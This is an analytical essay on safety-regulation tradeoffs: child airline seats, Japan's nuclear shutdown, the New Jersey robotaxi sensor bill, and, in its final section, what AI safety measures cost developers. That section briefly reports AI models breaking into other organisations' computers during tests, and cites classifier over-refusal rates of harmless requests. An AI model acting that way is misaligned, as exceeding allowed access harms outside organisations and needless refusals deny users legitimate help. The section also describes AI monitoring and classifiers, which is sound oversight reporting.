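The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) found that child restraints would have saved three infants in 32 years, and none since 1994. Flying had become so much safer that the FAA expected a rule requiring restraints to save only one more infant in the next 10 to 15 years. The rule would raise the average family's ticket costs by 45%. The FAA assumed that a third of families would then drive instead on trips of less than 500 miles, and 5% on trips of more than 1,000 miles. Overall, it estimated that 14% of families would switch to driving, leading to 72 additional deaths over ten years.

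The switching rates are guesses. The FAA admitted that nobody had established how readily travellers switch between planes and cars, and it based its one-third rate largely on the fact that 95% of all travellers on such trips already drive. But these families currently choose to fly, so they may be less willing to switch. The FAA also misread a figure from Newman and colleagues. It used 0.53 as the factor for careful family drivers, but that is their factor for rural interstates, which the FAA had already counted. Using their driver factor of 0.42 would cut the 72 deaths to about 57.

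Neither problem is enough to justify the rule. On the FAA's figures, it does net harm if more than about one family in 500 (0.2%) switches to driving. This threshold is much lower than the 2003 figure of 5.4% because child seats save fewer lives when aircraft seldom crash.

The NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) disputed the FAA's earlier forecasts. NTSB staff thought that models built on so few accidents, with no data on what families actually do, could not be trusted. They looked instead at years when Americans flew less. The largest drop followed the September 2001 attacks. Between 2000 and 2002, airline boardings fell by 8.3% and travel in cars and light trucks rose by 4%, yet the number of children under five killed in vehicles fell from 539 to 472.

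This comparison cannot settle the question. The FAA predicted about seven extra deaths a year, across all ages, on roads where tens of thousands die each year. Better car seats alone could hide an increase that small. Also, most people in a family that drives instead of flying are five or older.

The NTSB staff were more persuasive on price. Airlines filled only 73.4% of their seats in 2003, so many babies could have used an empty one at almost no cost. Most parents who drive to the airport already own a suitable car seat, and many check it as baggage. Newman and colleagues noted that the FAA's modelling supported letting parents reserve the neighbouring seat whenever a flight was not full. But by 2011, airlines were filling 83% of their seats.

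Spreading the cost over all passengers would prevent only some of the switch from flying to driving. Lap infants are about 1% of the people on board, so every fare would rise by about 1%, but the increase would affect thirty times as many travellers as it would if only parents paid. If all passengers responded to price as strongly as the FAA assumed families would, about 2.5 million people a year would switch to driving, compared with 3.6 million if parents paid.

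The NTSB staff also objected on principle that airlines make passengers stow their bags but let them hold a child of the same weight, and that nobody would exempt passengers over 80 from wearing a belt. This is a fair complaint if every passenger is owed the same protection, but it does not answer the FAA, which is comparing the risk to a baby on a lap with the risk to a whole family in a car. Bishai (2003), in an editorial published with the Newman study, warned against trading visible air tragedies for a greater number of predictable car crashes.

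The FAA still permits parents to hold babies on their laps, but "strongly discourages" it in *Flying with Children*. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight while three babies were on laps. None was reported hurt (Leib, 2024, *After Alaska Airlines scare, experts and a parent weigh in on babies*). The flight attendants' union renewed its call for a ban on lap infants in July 2025, according to the aviation blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2025). *Allow Carriers on Planes* (Kaufman, 2026) praises the decision not to impose a ban as a rare case of a regulator considering all the effects a ban would have. Discouraging the practice without banning it protects babies whose parents can afford a seat, without pushing other families to drive instead.

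### Japan's winters after Fukushima

Nobody has observed families driving instead of flying because of a child-seat rule, since the rule does not exist, but Japan's nuclear shutdown did happen. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and by May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi investigated whether people then heated their homes less and died of the cold.

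Each region of Japan had a single power company with regulated prices, and some companies had relied on reactors far more than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but only 15% in Chugoku, around Hiroshima. The economists collected monthly prices, electricity spending, temperatures and deaths for the 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. They allowed for each city's usual seasonal patterns and for nationwide changes, so that their result would depend on the differences in price.

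They found that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3% two months later, once people had seen their bills. Each additional hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by 0.028%, and a 10% price rise added about 0.01% to that effect. They calculated that higher electricity prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities over four years. Those cities hold 28% of the population, so the estimate scales up to more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

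Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi cite a projection that the accident itself may eventually cause about 130 deaths from radiation, and a newspaper count attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation. Together these slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths in the cities, so the shutdown killed more people than the accident only if the national figure is right. The first version of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) claimed in its abstract that the shutdown killed more people. The 2022 revision dropped the claim from the abstract but still makes the comparison in the text.

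The standard error on the price effect implies a range of roughly 400 to 2,200 deaths in the cities. Hours between 0 and 4°C were about as deadly as freezing ones, and the cities had five times as many of them, yet higher prices did not seem to make them deadlier. The estimated price effect for those hours is negative. It is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but at face value it would cancel all 1,280 deaths. Neidell and colleagues left it out of their count. They also left out deaths from the smoke of the extra coal and oil, which would raise the total.

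Closing Japan's other reactors could not undo the Fukushima accident, so the deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths a second accident might have caused. If the chance of another accident in those four years was 10%, that accident would have had to kill more than 45,000 people to outweigh 4,500 deaths from cold. Supporters of the shutdown can reply that Japan had just discovered how badly it had underestimated tsunamis, so nobody could be confident of the odds. A meltdown also makes land uninhabitable and drives people from their homes. Those are good reasons to stop and inspect the reactors, but weaker reasons to keep nearly all of them closed for years. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015.

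### Radiation limits

The evacuation deaths raise the same problem within the accident zone. Officials moved people, many of them old or ill, to protect them from radiation. Whether that was wise depends partly on how dangerous small doses are, an uncertainty that also underlies an American dispute about routine exposure.

American regulators limit a nuclear worker's dose to 50 millisieverts a year, and the dose a member of the public may receive from a licensed plant to 1 millisievert a year. Even below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty similar to the British one to do what is reasonably practicable. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. On the usual estimate, one millisievert adds about a 1-in-20,000 chance of a fatal cancer.

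Critics argue that nobody has demonstrated harm at such doses, which are lower than most people receive from natural sources each year. They say the pursuit of ever smaller doses has made nuclear power expensive, so utilities burn fuels whose pollution is known to kill. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the model and ALARA, with final rules due by November 2026. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told his department, which runs the national laboratories and weapons sites, to remove ALARA from its own rules.

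Defenders of the strict approach answer that a real benefit could easily be too small to measure. If 100,000 people each received one millisievert, the model predicts five deaths, on top of roughly 20,000 cancer deaths that would happen anyway. No survey could detect that increase, so evidence has to come from larger groups and longer exposure. In a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, cancer deaths rose with dose, with no sign that the risk per unit of dose was smaller at low doses. Defenders also point out that the word "reasonably" already allows an operator to refuse a measure that costs too much.

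Comparing the cost of reducing doses with the value of the deaths avoided can settle part of the dispute without settling the science. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million and the linear model is correct, sparing one worker one millisievert is worth about $710. Spending $10,000 to do so is wasteful even on the assumptions of the model's defenders, while spending $100 is well worth it unless the model greatly overstates the risk. A reactor's total cost is a poor guide to whether dose reductions are worthwhile, because much of it pays for protection against accidents rather than for reducing routine doses.

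### Counting what people do instead

Before overriding a cheaper choice, a regulator should count the risk of what people will do instead. Suppose a rule affects N trips, a share s of them moves to an alternative, and each of those trips becomes riskier by d. The rule saves lives on balance only if

deaths prevented > N × s × d

Regulators seldom know s, but they can calculate how large it must be to reverse the result, as Newman and colleagues did, and judge whether that value is plausible.

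Any company can claim that a new rule will push its customers to something worse, so the claim should be backed by numbers. It is strong for child seats because the extra fare is large, driving is much more dangerous than flying, and the rule would save very few lives in the air. The claim is weak for rear-view cameras, since a $142 camera adds less than 1% to the price of a new car and few buyers would keep an older, less safe car to avoid paying that.

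A government can sometimes keep a stricter safety measure and reduce the harm caused by how people respond to it. Japan could have kept its reactors closed and subsidised household electricity in the coldest months. Taxpayers would have paid for the subsidy, and the extra smoke from fossil-fuel power plants would have remained, but fewer people would have had a reason to turn off the heating.

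## Robotaxis without lidar and the New Jersey sensor bill

A robotaxi has no driver, so it relies on sensors to detect its surroundings. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and runs the largest American fleet, also uses radar and lidar, which make each car more expensive. In May 2026, a committee of the New Jersey Senate adopted a bill that would keep camera-only robotaxis off the state's roads. Congress required rear-view cameras and train control after years of deaths that the equipment could have prevented. New Jersey, however, would be choosing between two designs before camera-only robotaxis have driven enough miles to establish their rate of fatal crashes.

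### What the sensors measure

A camera records light. It is the only one of the three sensors that can read a sign or detect whether a traffic light is red. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from an object's size or from how the image changes as the car moves. A camera also needs light and contrast. Glare, mud or heavy rain can blind it.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, which gives an object's distance and speed directly. It works in darkness and fog, but its resolution is low. An ordinary car radar can fail to distinguish a stationary car from a bridge above the road, so carmakers often program the software to ignore many echoes from stationary objects.

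Lidar does something similar with laser pulses. A pulse that hits an object 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second, and many pulses together give a detailed three-dimensional shape, day or night. Lidar cannot detect colour, and fog, snow and spray scatter its light. The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors* (2026) says both lidar and radar cope far better than cameras in fog, but this is much truer of radar.

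Most developers combine all three. DeMattia, in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*, lists Zoox and Nuro alongside Waymo, and adds that the carmakers Rivian and Lucid plan to put lidar in future models. But Tesla is not quite alone, since the Chinese carmaker Xpeng began dropping lidar in 2024.

### Why Tesla removed its radar

In May 2021 Tesla stopped including radar in the Model 3 and Model Y cars it sold in North America, and it later switched off the radar in cars already on the road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that it had done so "to increase safety". His main argument is that two kinds of sensor will sometimes disagree, which he calls sensor contention, and the computer may then act on the wrong one. He also argues that people drive by sight, so good enough software should be able to do the same.

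Cost was also part of the case. At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary". ArenaEV, a car news site, and Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* point out that leaving out radar and lidar saves money. Electrek calls this saving central to Tesla's plan for the Cybercab, a cheap robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision until 2022, said that year that Tesla has to buy, calibrate and maintain every extra sensor, which takes its engineers' attention away from the cameras.

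The saving is therefore well documented, but it is unclear how much it influenced the decision. No public evidence shows Tesla's staff rejecting a sensor because of its price, as GM's engineers rejected a fix for the ignition switch. Tesla also switched off radars that customers had already paid for, which supports Musk's account because it saved no hardware, though it did spare Tesla from maintaining two versions of its software.

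Later events give some support to both sides. In 2021 NHTSA stopped listing features such as automatic braking for the camera-only cars until it could confirm that the features worked without radar, and the insurers' institute IIHS withdrew its safety award. IIHS restored the award after the cars passed its tests, which did not cover darkness or fog. But in early 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 owners of recent Model 3s and Model Ys complained that their cars braked for no reason. Karpathy had said that dropping radar would reduce such false braking.

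Tesla's removal of radar is also weak evidence about lidar. The radar was inexpensive and gave a coarse picture. Lidar measures shapes precisely, so it would create fewer of the conflicts Musk described. Tesla has bought lidar units, which developers use to check how well their cameras judge distance.

Tesla may now have another reason to leave out lidar. In 2016 it told buyers that every new car had the hardware it needed to drive itself. If Tesla added lidar to its robotaxis, millions of owners could ask why their own cars lacked it. This is an inference from the company's incentives, but it would explain why Tesla still leaves lidar out even though its price has fallen steeply.

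### What lidar costs now

In the early 2010s a lidar for a self-driving test car cost about $75,000. Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut this by 90% by building its own. In late 2024 Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, said it would start selling its main model for ordinary cars in 2025 for less than $200. A robotaxi needs several units, some with a longer range, as well as radar and a computer that can handle the extra data.

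Waymo has also reduced its sensors, giving lower cost as one reason, but unlike Tesla it has kept lidar. Its fifth-generation equipment had five lidars and 29 cameras, while the sixth has four lidars, six radars and 13 cameras.

Suppose the extra sensors add $2,000 to the price of a robotaxi that drives 300,000 miles in its life. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death prevented, they are worth their price if they save one life for every 7,100 cars. Those cars would drive about 2.1 billion miles. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be involved in about 25 deaths over that distance, and the sensors would need to prevent the equivalent of about one in 25. If the equipment cost $10,000, they would need to prevent about one in five. Both fractions double if the robotaxi already causes half as many deaths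 as a human driver, because there are fewer deaths left to prevent.

A working taxi spreads the price of its sensors over many miles, so a price of $2,000 is easy to justify. Tesla's calculation is different because it has developed its robotaxi software for the cars it sells to the public. It delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025. Putting one $200 lidar on each would cost about $320 million a year, and most of those cars may never carry a paying passenger.

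### What a second sensor adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's cameras miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 and its radar misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same obstacle only once in 10 million (10,000 × 1,000). Adding radar therefore makes the car a thousand times less likely to miss an obstacle than it would be with cameras alone, even though radar misses ten times as many obstacles as the cameras do.

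The sensors' misses are often related. Engineers call the failure of a system and its backup from the same condition a common-cause failure. Spray from a lorry, for example, can blind cameras and lidar at the same time. If the cameras miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, and a tenth of those misses come from conditions that also blind the second sensor, the car will miss 1 obstacle in 100,000 from these shared failures alone.

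| Share of camera misses that come from conditions blinding both sensors | Obstacles that both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

With a 10% share, the backup still makes the car ten times better than cameras alone, but it provides only a hundredth of the protection that multiplying the two miss rates would give. Improving the second sensor so that it missed 1 obstacle in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would hardly help, because the combined miss rate would only go from 1 in 99,000 to about 1 in 100,000. A third sensor that works in the conditions that defeat the other two would help far more. Even if it missed 1 obstacle in 100, it would bring the combined rate back to about 1 in 10 million. Extra cameras would not achieve this, because darkness would affect all of them, even though they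 could make up for a broken lens.

These sums assume that the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle. Musk's objection has merit here, because adding a sensor under that rule makes misses rarer (the miss rates multiply) but adds false alarms. If the cameras raise one false alarm in 10,000 miles and the radar one in 1,000, the car brakes unnecessarily about 11 times in 10,000 miles. Braking only when both sensors agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses every obstacle that either sensor misses, or about 11 in 10,000, which is more than it would miss with cameras alone.

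A third sensor helps here as well, because two can outvote one. If the third also misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and all the misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 1 in 830,000. Real software weighs the strength of each signal and tracks objects over time instead of counting votes. Sensor contention is an engineering problem, but aircraft designers have worked on it for decades. The 737 MAX shows the danger of avoiding it by relying on one sensor.

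More sensors cannot help if the software misjudges what they detect. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, and the operator in this car was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB faulted the operator's inattention and Uber's weak safety oversight.

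### What the New Jersey bill requires

The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), which the committee adopted on 11 May, would create a three-year state pilot programme and ban anyone from operating a driverless car outside it. Section 4(e) would require every car to have "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities". If the cameras fail, the other sensors must be able to detect and track obstacles while the car comes to a safe stop.

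The bill doesn't name lidar or radar, although Rock (2026), arguing against it in the *New Jersey Globe*, wrote that it would require both on every car. Radar and a heat-sensing infrared system might satisfy it, if regulators accepted infrared as distinct from a camera. DeMattia thinks the vague wording is probably good because it leaves room for new technology.

The clause is also narrower than its supporters imply. It requires the car to stop safely if its cameras fail, such as when mud covers them. A working camera that cannot pick out someone in a dark coat on a dark road has not obviously failed. A company could arguably comply with sensors that take over only in an emergency. That would avoid sensor contention in normal driving, but it would not help the car detect obstacles that working cameras miss.

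The bill seems to have gained its sensor requirement when it dropped the requirement for a driver. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 3968* (2026), the companion bill as first filed, lists no sensors but requires a trained person in the driver's seat of every car. The May text allows cars with nobody in them and requires backup sensors in every car. The committee has not explained the change in the text, but a trained driver and backup sensors both serve to catch what the main system misses.

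The New Jersey bill would require a company to complete 50,000 miles on the state's public roads with a driver on board before removing the driver. The car must do this without a "major incident", or at least without one that was its fault. The bill does not define a major incident. If it means a crash serious enough for a police report, American drivers cause about one per 500,000 miles. A car as safe as the average driver would then pass about 90% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would pass 37% of the time. The requirement would therefore catch a very bad system but would not separate good systems from mediocre ones.

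Companies must also show at least $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds to pay for the harm a car does. This is about a third of the value the Department of Transportation puts on one death. Large companies can insure themselves, so there may be no outside insurer to examine the design and charge more for a riskier one. The bill does make the company liable, without a cap, for deaths and injuries from a driverless car's "improper operation". It therefore uses both liability and a design rule, which is often the best approach in Shavell's model.

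Other clauses in the bill would limit the service more than the sensor requirement would. Driverless cars could not enter school zones, construction zones or areas with many pedestrian accidents, and driverless taxis could use only "designated highways". The bill would also ban driverless cars from operating in extreme weather, one of the conditions where radar is most valuable.

### A bill that has not moved

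In July 2026 The Next Web wrote that New Jersey was "about to become the first state" with a sensor mandate, and DeMattia reported that the bill was heading for a vote, but it had not moved since spring. LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, which tracks state bills, lists its last action as the Senate sending it to the Budget and Appropriations Committee on 11 May. On 1 June an Assembly committee approved its own substitute for the companion bill and sent it to the Assembly's appropriations committee. In early November, Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types* reported that the Senate bill was still in the budget committee.

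The New Jersey bill still needs approval from that committee, both houses and the governor. The legislative session lasts through 2027, so it can still pass despite the delay. Electrek and The Next Web described a nearly identical bill in New York as pending in July, and neither reported that it was close to passing.

### Safety or favouritism

Andrew Zwicker, the bill's main sponsor, is a state senator and a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. He became interested in robotaxis after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. He denies targeting Tesla and says the evidence does not yet show that a single type of sensor with software can handle what human drivers can.

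Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, supports this view. He told The Verge, a technology magazine, that a car needs lidar to drive at all hours on most of New Jersey's roads today. He also argues that flaws can go unnoticed in a small test fleet and appear as it grows. If a fault causes a serious crash once in 10 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 cars would have one such crash every two years, which the company might attribute to bad luck, while a fleet of 10,000 would have about one a week.

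Tesla calls the bill "anti-competitive favoritism" in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, a campaign page for its customers, and wants a technology-neutral law based on how cars perform. Electrek reported that owners sent Zwicker about 4,000 emails in a day, many from people who feared losing the driver-assistance features in their cars. The sensor rule would not affect those features, which still require a driver's attention.

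The bill's text only partly supports the charge of favouritism. Tesla is the best-known company that the sensor clause would exclude, and Waymo already complies with it. But the bill would damage Waymo's business too, because school zones and busy pedestrian areas are hard to avoid in a city. The bill also requires controls that let a person take over, which Electrek thinks would rule out the Cybercab. That requirement could also exclude Zoox, whose robotaxi has lidar and radar but no steering wheel. Legislators who wanted to give Waymo the New Jersey market would have written a different bill. According to Electrek, this one follows recommendations from SAVE-US, a non-profit that wants tighter oversight of the whole industry.

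Under the bill, authorised companies could carry paying passengers without a driver, though only on roads the state designates. Tesla's claim that the bill leaves no route to commercial service is therefore wrong, or at least overstated.

Tesla has a stronger case when it asks for a rule about results. A performance standard would let it use cameras wherever it could show that they work, and it already limits its service in this way. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, reported in October that the company had extended its hours in Austin, Texas, from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk explained that Tesla was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Tesla therefore loses business at night because it uses cheaper sensors. This limit is consistent with Koopman's argument, because he claims only that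 a car needs lidar to operate at all hours.

But a performance standard would not necessarily settle the dispute in Tesla's favour. A regulator could turn section 4(e) into a test by covering all of a moving car's cameras and requiring the car to stop without hitting anything. The test would not name a sensor, and no camera-only car could pass it. If the tester covered only one camera, a Tesla might pass using the others. The dispute is therefore partly about which failures a car must survive, and a regulator has to decide that whichever kind of rule it writes.

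Musk's comparison with human drivers leads to the same choice. About three-quarters of the pedestrians who die on American roads are hit in the dark. A car that sees only as well as a person would have the same trouble seeing them, which lidar could remove. DeMattia quotes Koopman's reply that human brains are more powerful than AI "because we understand". That argument is about today's software and gets weaker as software improves, but poor visibility at night will remain.

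Keeping Tesla out could also lead to more deaths, since its customers may end up in a more dangerous car. Suppose that camera-only robotaxis cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and that the bill moves 100 million miles a year from Teslas to human-driven cars. About 0.6 more people would die each year. If the passengers took Waymos instead, there might be no extra deaths. The Next Web reported that Tesla had 42 driverless cars in all of Texas in July. That fleet could not have driven close to 100 million miles a year. Any extra deaths from excluding Tesla would therefore be few for now, but would grow with its fleet.

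### What crash records can show

Waymo claims that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over the same distance, according to New Jersey 101.5, a radio station. Waymo chose the comparison, and it operates only in areas it has prepared for, few of which have snowy winters. But the claimed reduction is large enough that it could be substantially overstated and Waymo's cars would still have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

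The claim does not show how much of the difference comes from lidar, because Waymo also uses detailed maps and remote staff, and it spent many years testing with drivers on board. Its vehicles have also made mistakes of judgement despite having three kinds of sensor. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct software that let them drive past stopped school buses.

Evidence on the camera-only cars is much thinner. By early 2026 Tesla had reported more than a dozen robotaxi crashes in Austin to NHTSA, most of them with an employee on board, but had kept its descriptions of the crashes confidential. Minor collisions are common in city traffic, so a crash count without descriptions or reliable mileage is weak evidence of how safe the cars are. At 50,000 miles a year each, 42 cars would take about 40 years to cover the distance over which human drivers are involved in one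 death.

Far more Teslas use the company's supervised driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million of them after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation is directly relevant to the sensor dispute because cameras should do worst in these conditions. But each car had a driver who was supposed to be watching, and nobody has shown that radar or lidar would have prevented all four crashes. Electrek also cites a demonstration in which a camera-only car drove into a wall painted to look like a road, while a lidar-equipped car detected it. This shows that cameras can be fooled, but drivers are unlikely to encounter such a wall on a real road.

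A better comparison would use the same car with and without the extra sensors. Waymo could replay its recorded drives using only the camera data, count the obstacles its software missed, and record how often lidar or radar had detected them and in what conditions. The results would replace the invented numbers in the redundancy table. They would probably exaggerate the value of lidar, because Waymo trained its software to use it. A state could still ask every company for such figures before deciding which sensors to require.

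### Federal plans and California's law

The federal government intends to write a performance standard. The Department of Transportation's strategy of 3 September 2026 creates no binding obligations but announces work on minimum standards of competence for automated driving (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda, on an Office of Management and Budget website, describes tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and measures to predict and track how safely the cars behave. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration wanted rules on how driverless cars behave on the road.

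This is close to what Tesla asks for, but it is a long way off. The agenda planned an advance notice for October 2026, which would ask for comments before the agency proposed a rule. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a mid-November survey of the agency's work, covers new proposals on tyres and on the lights of automated vehicles but does not list the notice. The rear-view camera rule, which had a much simpler test, took six years from the Act to the final text. If New Jersey passed its bill next year, the three-year pilot could well be over before a federal standard took effect.

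When a federal standard covers an aspect of vehicle performance, federal law bars states from setting a different one. No federal standard covers the sensors of a self-driving car, so New Jersey has room to act for now, though Tesla could still challenge the bill in court. The strategy keeps the traditional split, in which NHTSA regulates vehicles and equipment while states handle licensing, registration and traffic law. A sensor rule looks like equipment regulation, even if New Jersey presents it as a condition for joining a pilot. Congress could also choose the hardware itself, and Souweidane (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, lists standardising certain automated-vehicle technologies among its options.

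Other places are regulating the service instead of the sensors. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes a bill in Washington, D.C., that would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile to discourage circling by empty cars.

California, where Waymo runs much of its service, enacted Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), most of it takes effect in July 2028 and deals with driverless cars that get stuck or get in the way. Companies must immediately send a technician to a car that blocks traffic or an emergency scene, and use only remote drivers who are in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Cities and counties can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency workers for more than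 30 minutes. In July 2026, NHTSA had warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services.

The law does not mention lidar, but it addresses a common-cause failure that extra sensors cannot prevent. All the cars in a fleet run the same software and depend on the same remote staff, so one problem can stop many of them at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at many of the dark junctions. Under the new law, a company must tell local authorities immediately where its cars are during such a failure, send people to move those it cannot recover remotely, and have enough communications capacity for the largest number of cars that might need help at the same time.

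## What safety measures cost AI developers, and which they cut or paid for

Outsiders can estimate what Tesla saves by leaving lidar off a car because a lidar unit has a price. The safety costs of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are harder to estimate. These costs are mostly computer time, engineers' time and delay, and nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published the most. In 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and both then accepted safety costs that no law required.

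### Computing power

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train models and run them for users. The compute overhead of a safety measure is the extra computing it uses, as a share of what the AI system would use without it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a monitoring system for its riskiest internal work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 20% applies only to the work being monitored, and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the overhead.

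With a fixed supply of chips, a 20% computing overhead turns a ten-week job into a twelve-week one. If the riskiest work took a quarter of OpenAI's computing, a 20% overhead on that work would be only 5% across the company.

The computing used for monitoring could otherwise have earned money. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because use of its new model GPT-6 Astra had left it short of capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. When a company is turning customers away, an hour of chip time spent on monitoring costs it revenue as well as the rent on the chips.

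Misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for content such as help with weapons, used to cost about as much as OpenAI's monitoring does now. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users, and in January 2026 that a redesigned version added about 1%. The cost of an AI safety measure, like the price of lidar, can fall so fast that a decision to do without it is soon out of date.

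Safety research also needs computing power. On 17 September, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, while research and development driven by AI used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had moved 5 to 10% of its compute towards safety.

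| Measure | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% extra | Computing for its riskiest internal work |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% extra | Computing for answering users |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | About 1% extra | Computing for answering users |
| Anthropic's safety work, July 2026 | About 6% | Computing for research and development |
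| OpenAI's shift towards safety, September 2026 | 5 to 10% | The company's computing |

These figures cannot be added together or used to rank the two companies, because each is a share of something different. Chen's figure is also a change, so the total is unknown. Anthropic's figure covers a single week, just before the company disclosed its own break-ins. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Six per cent of research computing seems low by comparison, although some safety research depends more on staff than on computing.

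AI developers decide what counts as safety spending. Much of what they count is work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its users and developers intend. A model that follows instructions better is safer in some respects and easier to sell, so part of this spending would make commercial sense even if nobody worried about accidents.

### Staff and refused requests

In the months before November 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If 150 people each cost $1 million a year, which is a guess, the annual bill is $150 million. That is under 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half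 of 2026 alone (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). Anthropic loses more by giving up the work these people would have done on the next model.

A safety measure costs a developer money when it blocks a harmless request and the customer goes elsewhere. With its first classifiers, Anthropic refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. It reported 0.05% for the redesigned version. Such refusals mainly affect a few users, such as a biologist whose normal questions resemble those of someone making a weapon.

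A company that does not trust its misuse classifiers can keep the model from most customers, which costs far more. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic is holding back some newer models from general release until its classifiers improve.

### What a delay costs

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to describe the commercial risk of delay to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, acknowledges that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes that warning and reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. Anthropic therefore has a lot to lose if a new model is late.

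The prospectus puts no price on a delay, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it grew by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. That implies about $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Suppose that all growth comes from new models and continues at 45% a quarter. A six-week delay then pushes the whole revenue curve back by six weeks, and each later quarter brings in

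1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%

less than it would have. At the third quarter's level, that is about $2.6 billion a quarter. The true loss is probably smaller, because some growth comes from new customers for existing models, and a company that starts training late may make up some of the time.

An AI developer that pauses training still has to pay rent on its chips. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business. But a company short of computing capacity can use the chips to serve customers during the pause.

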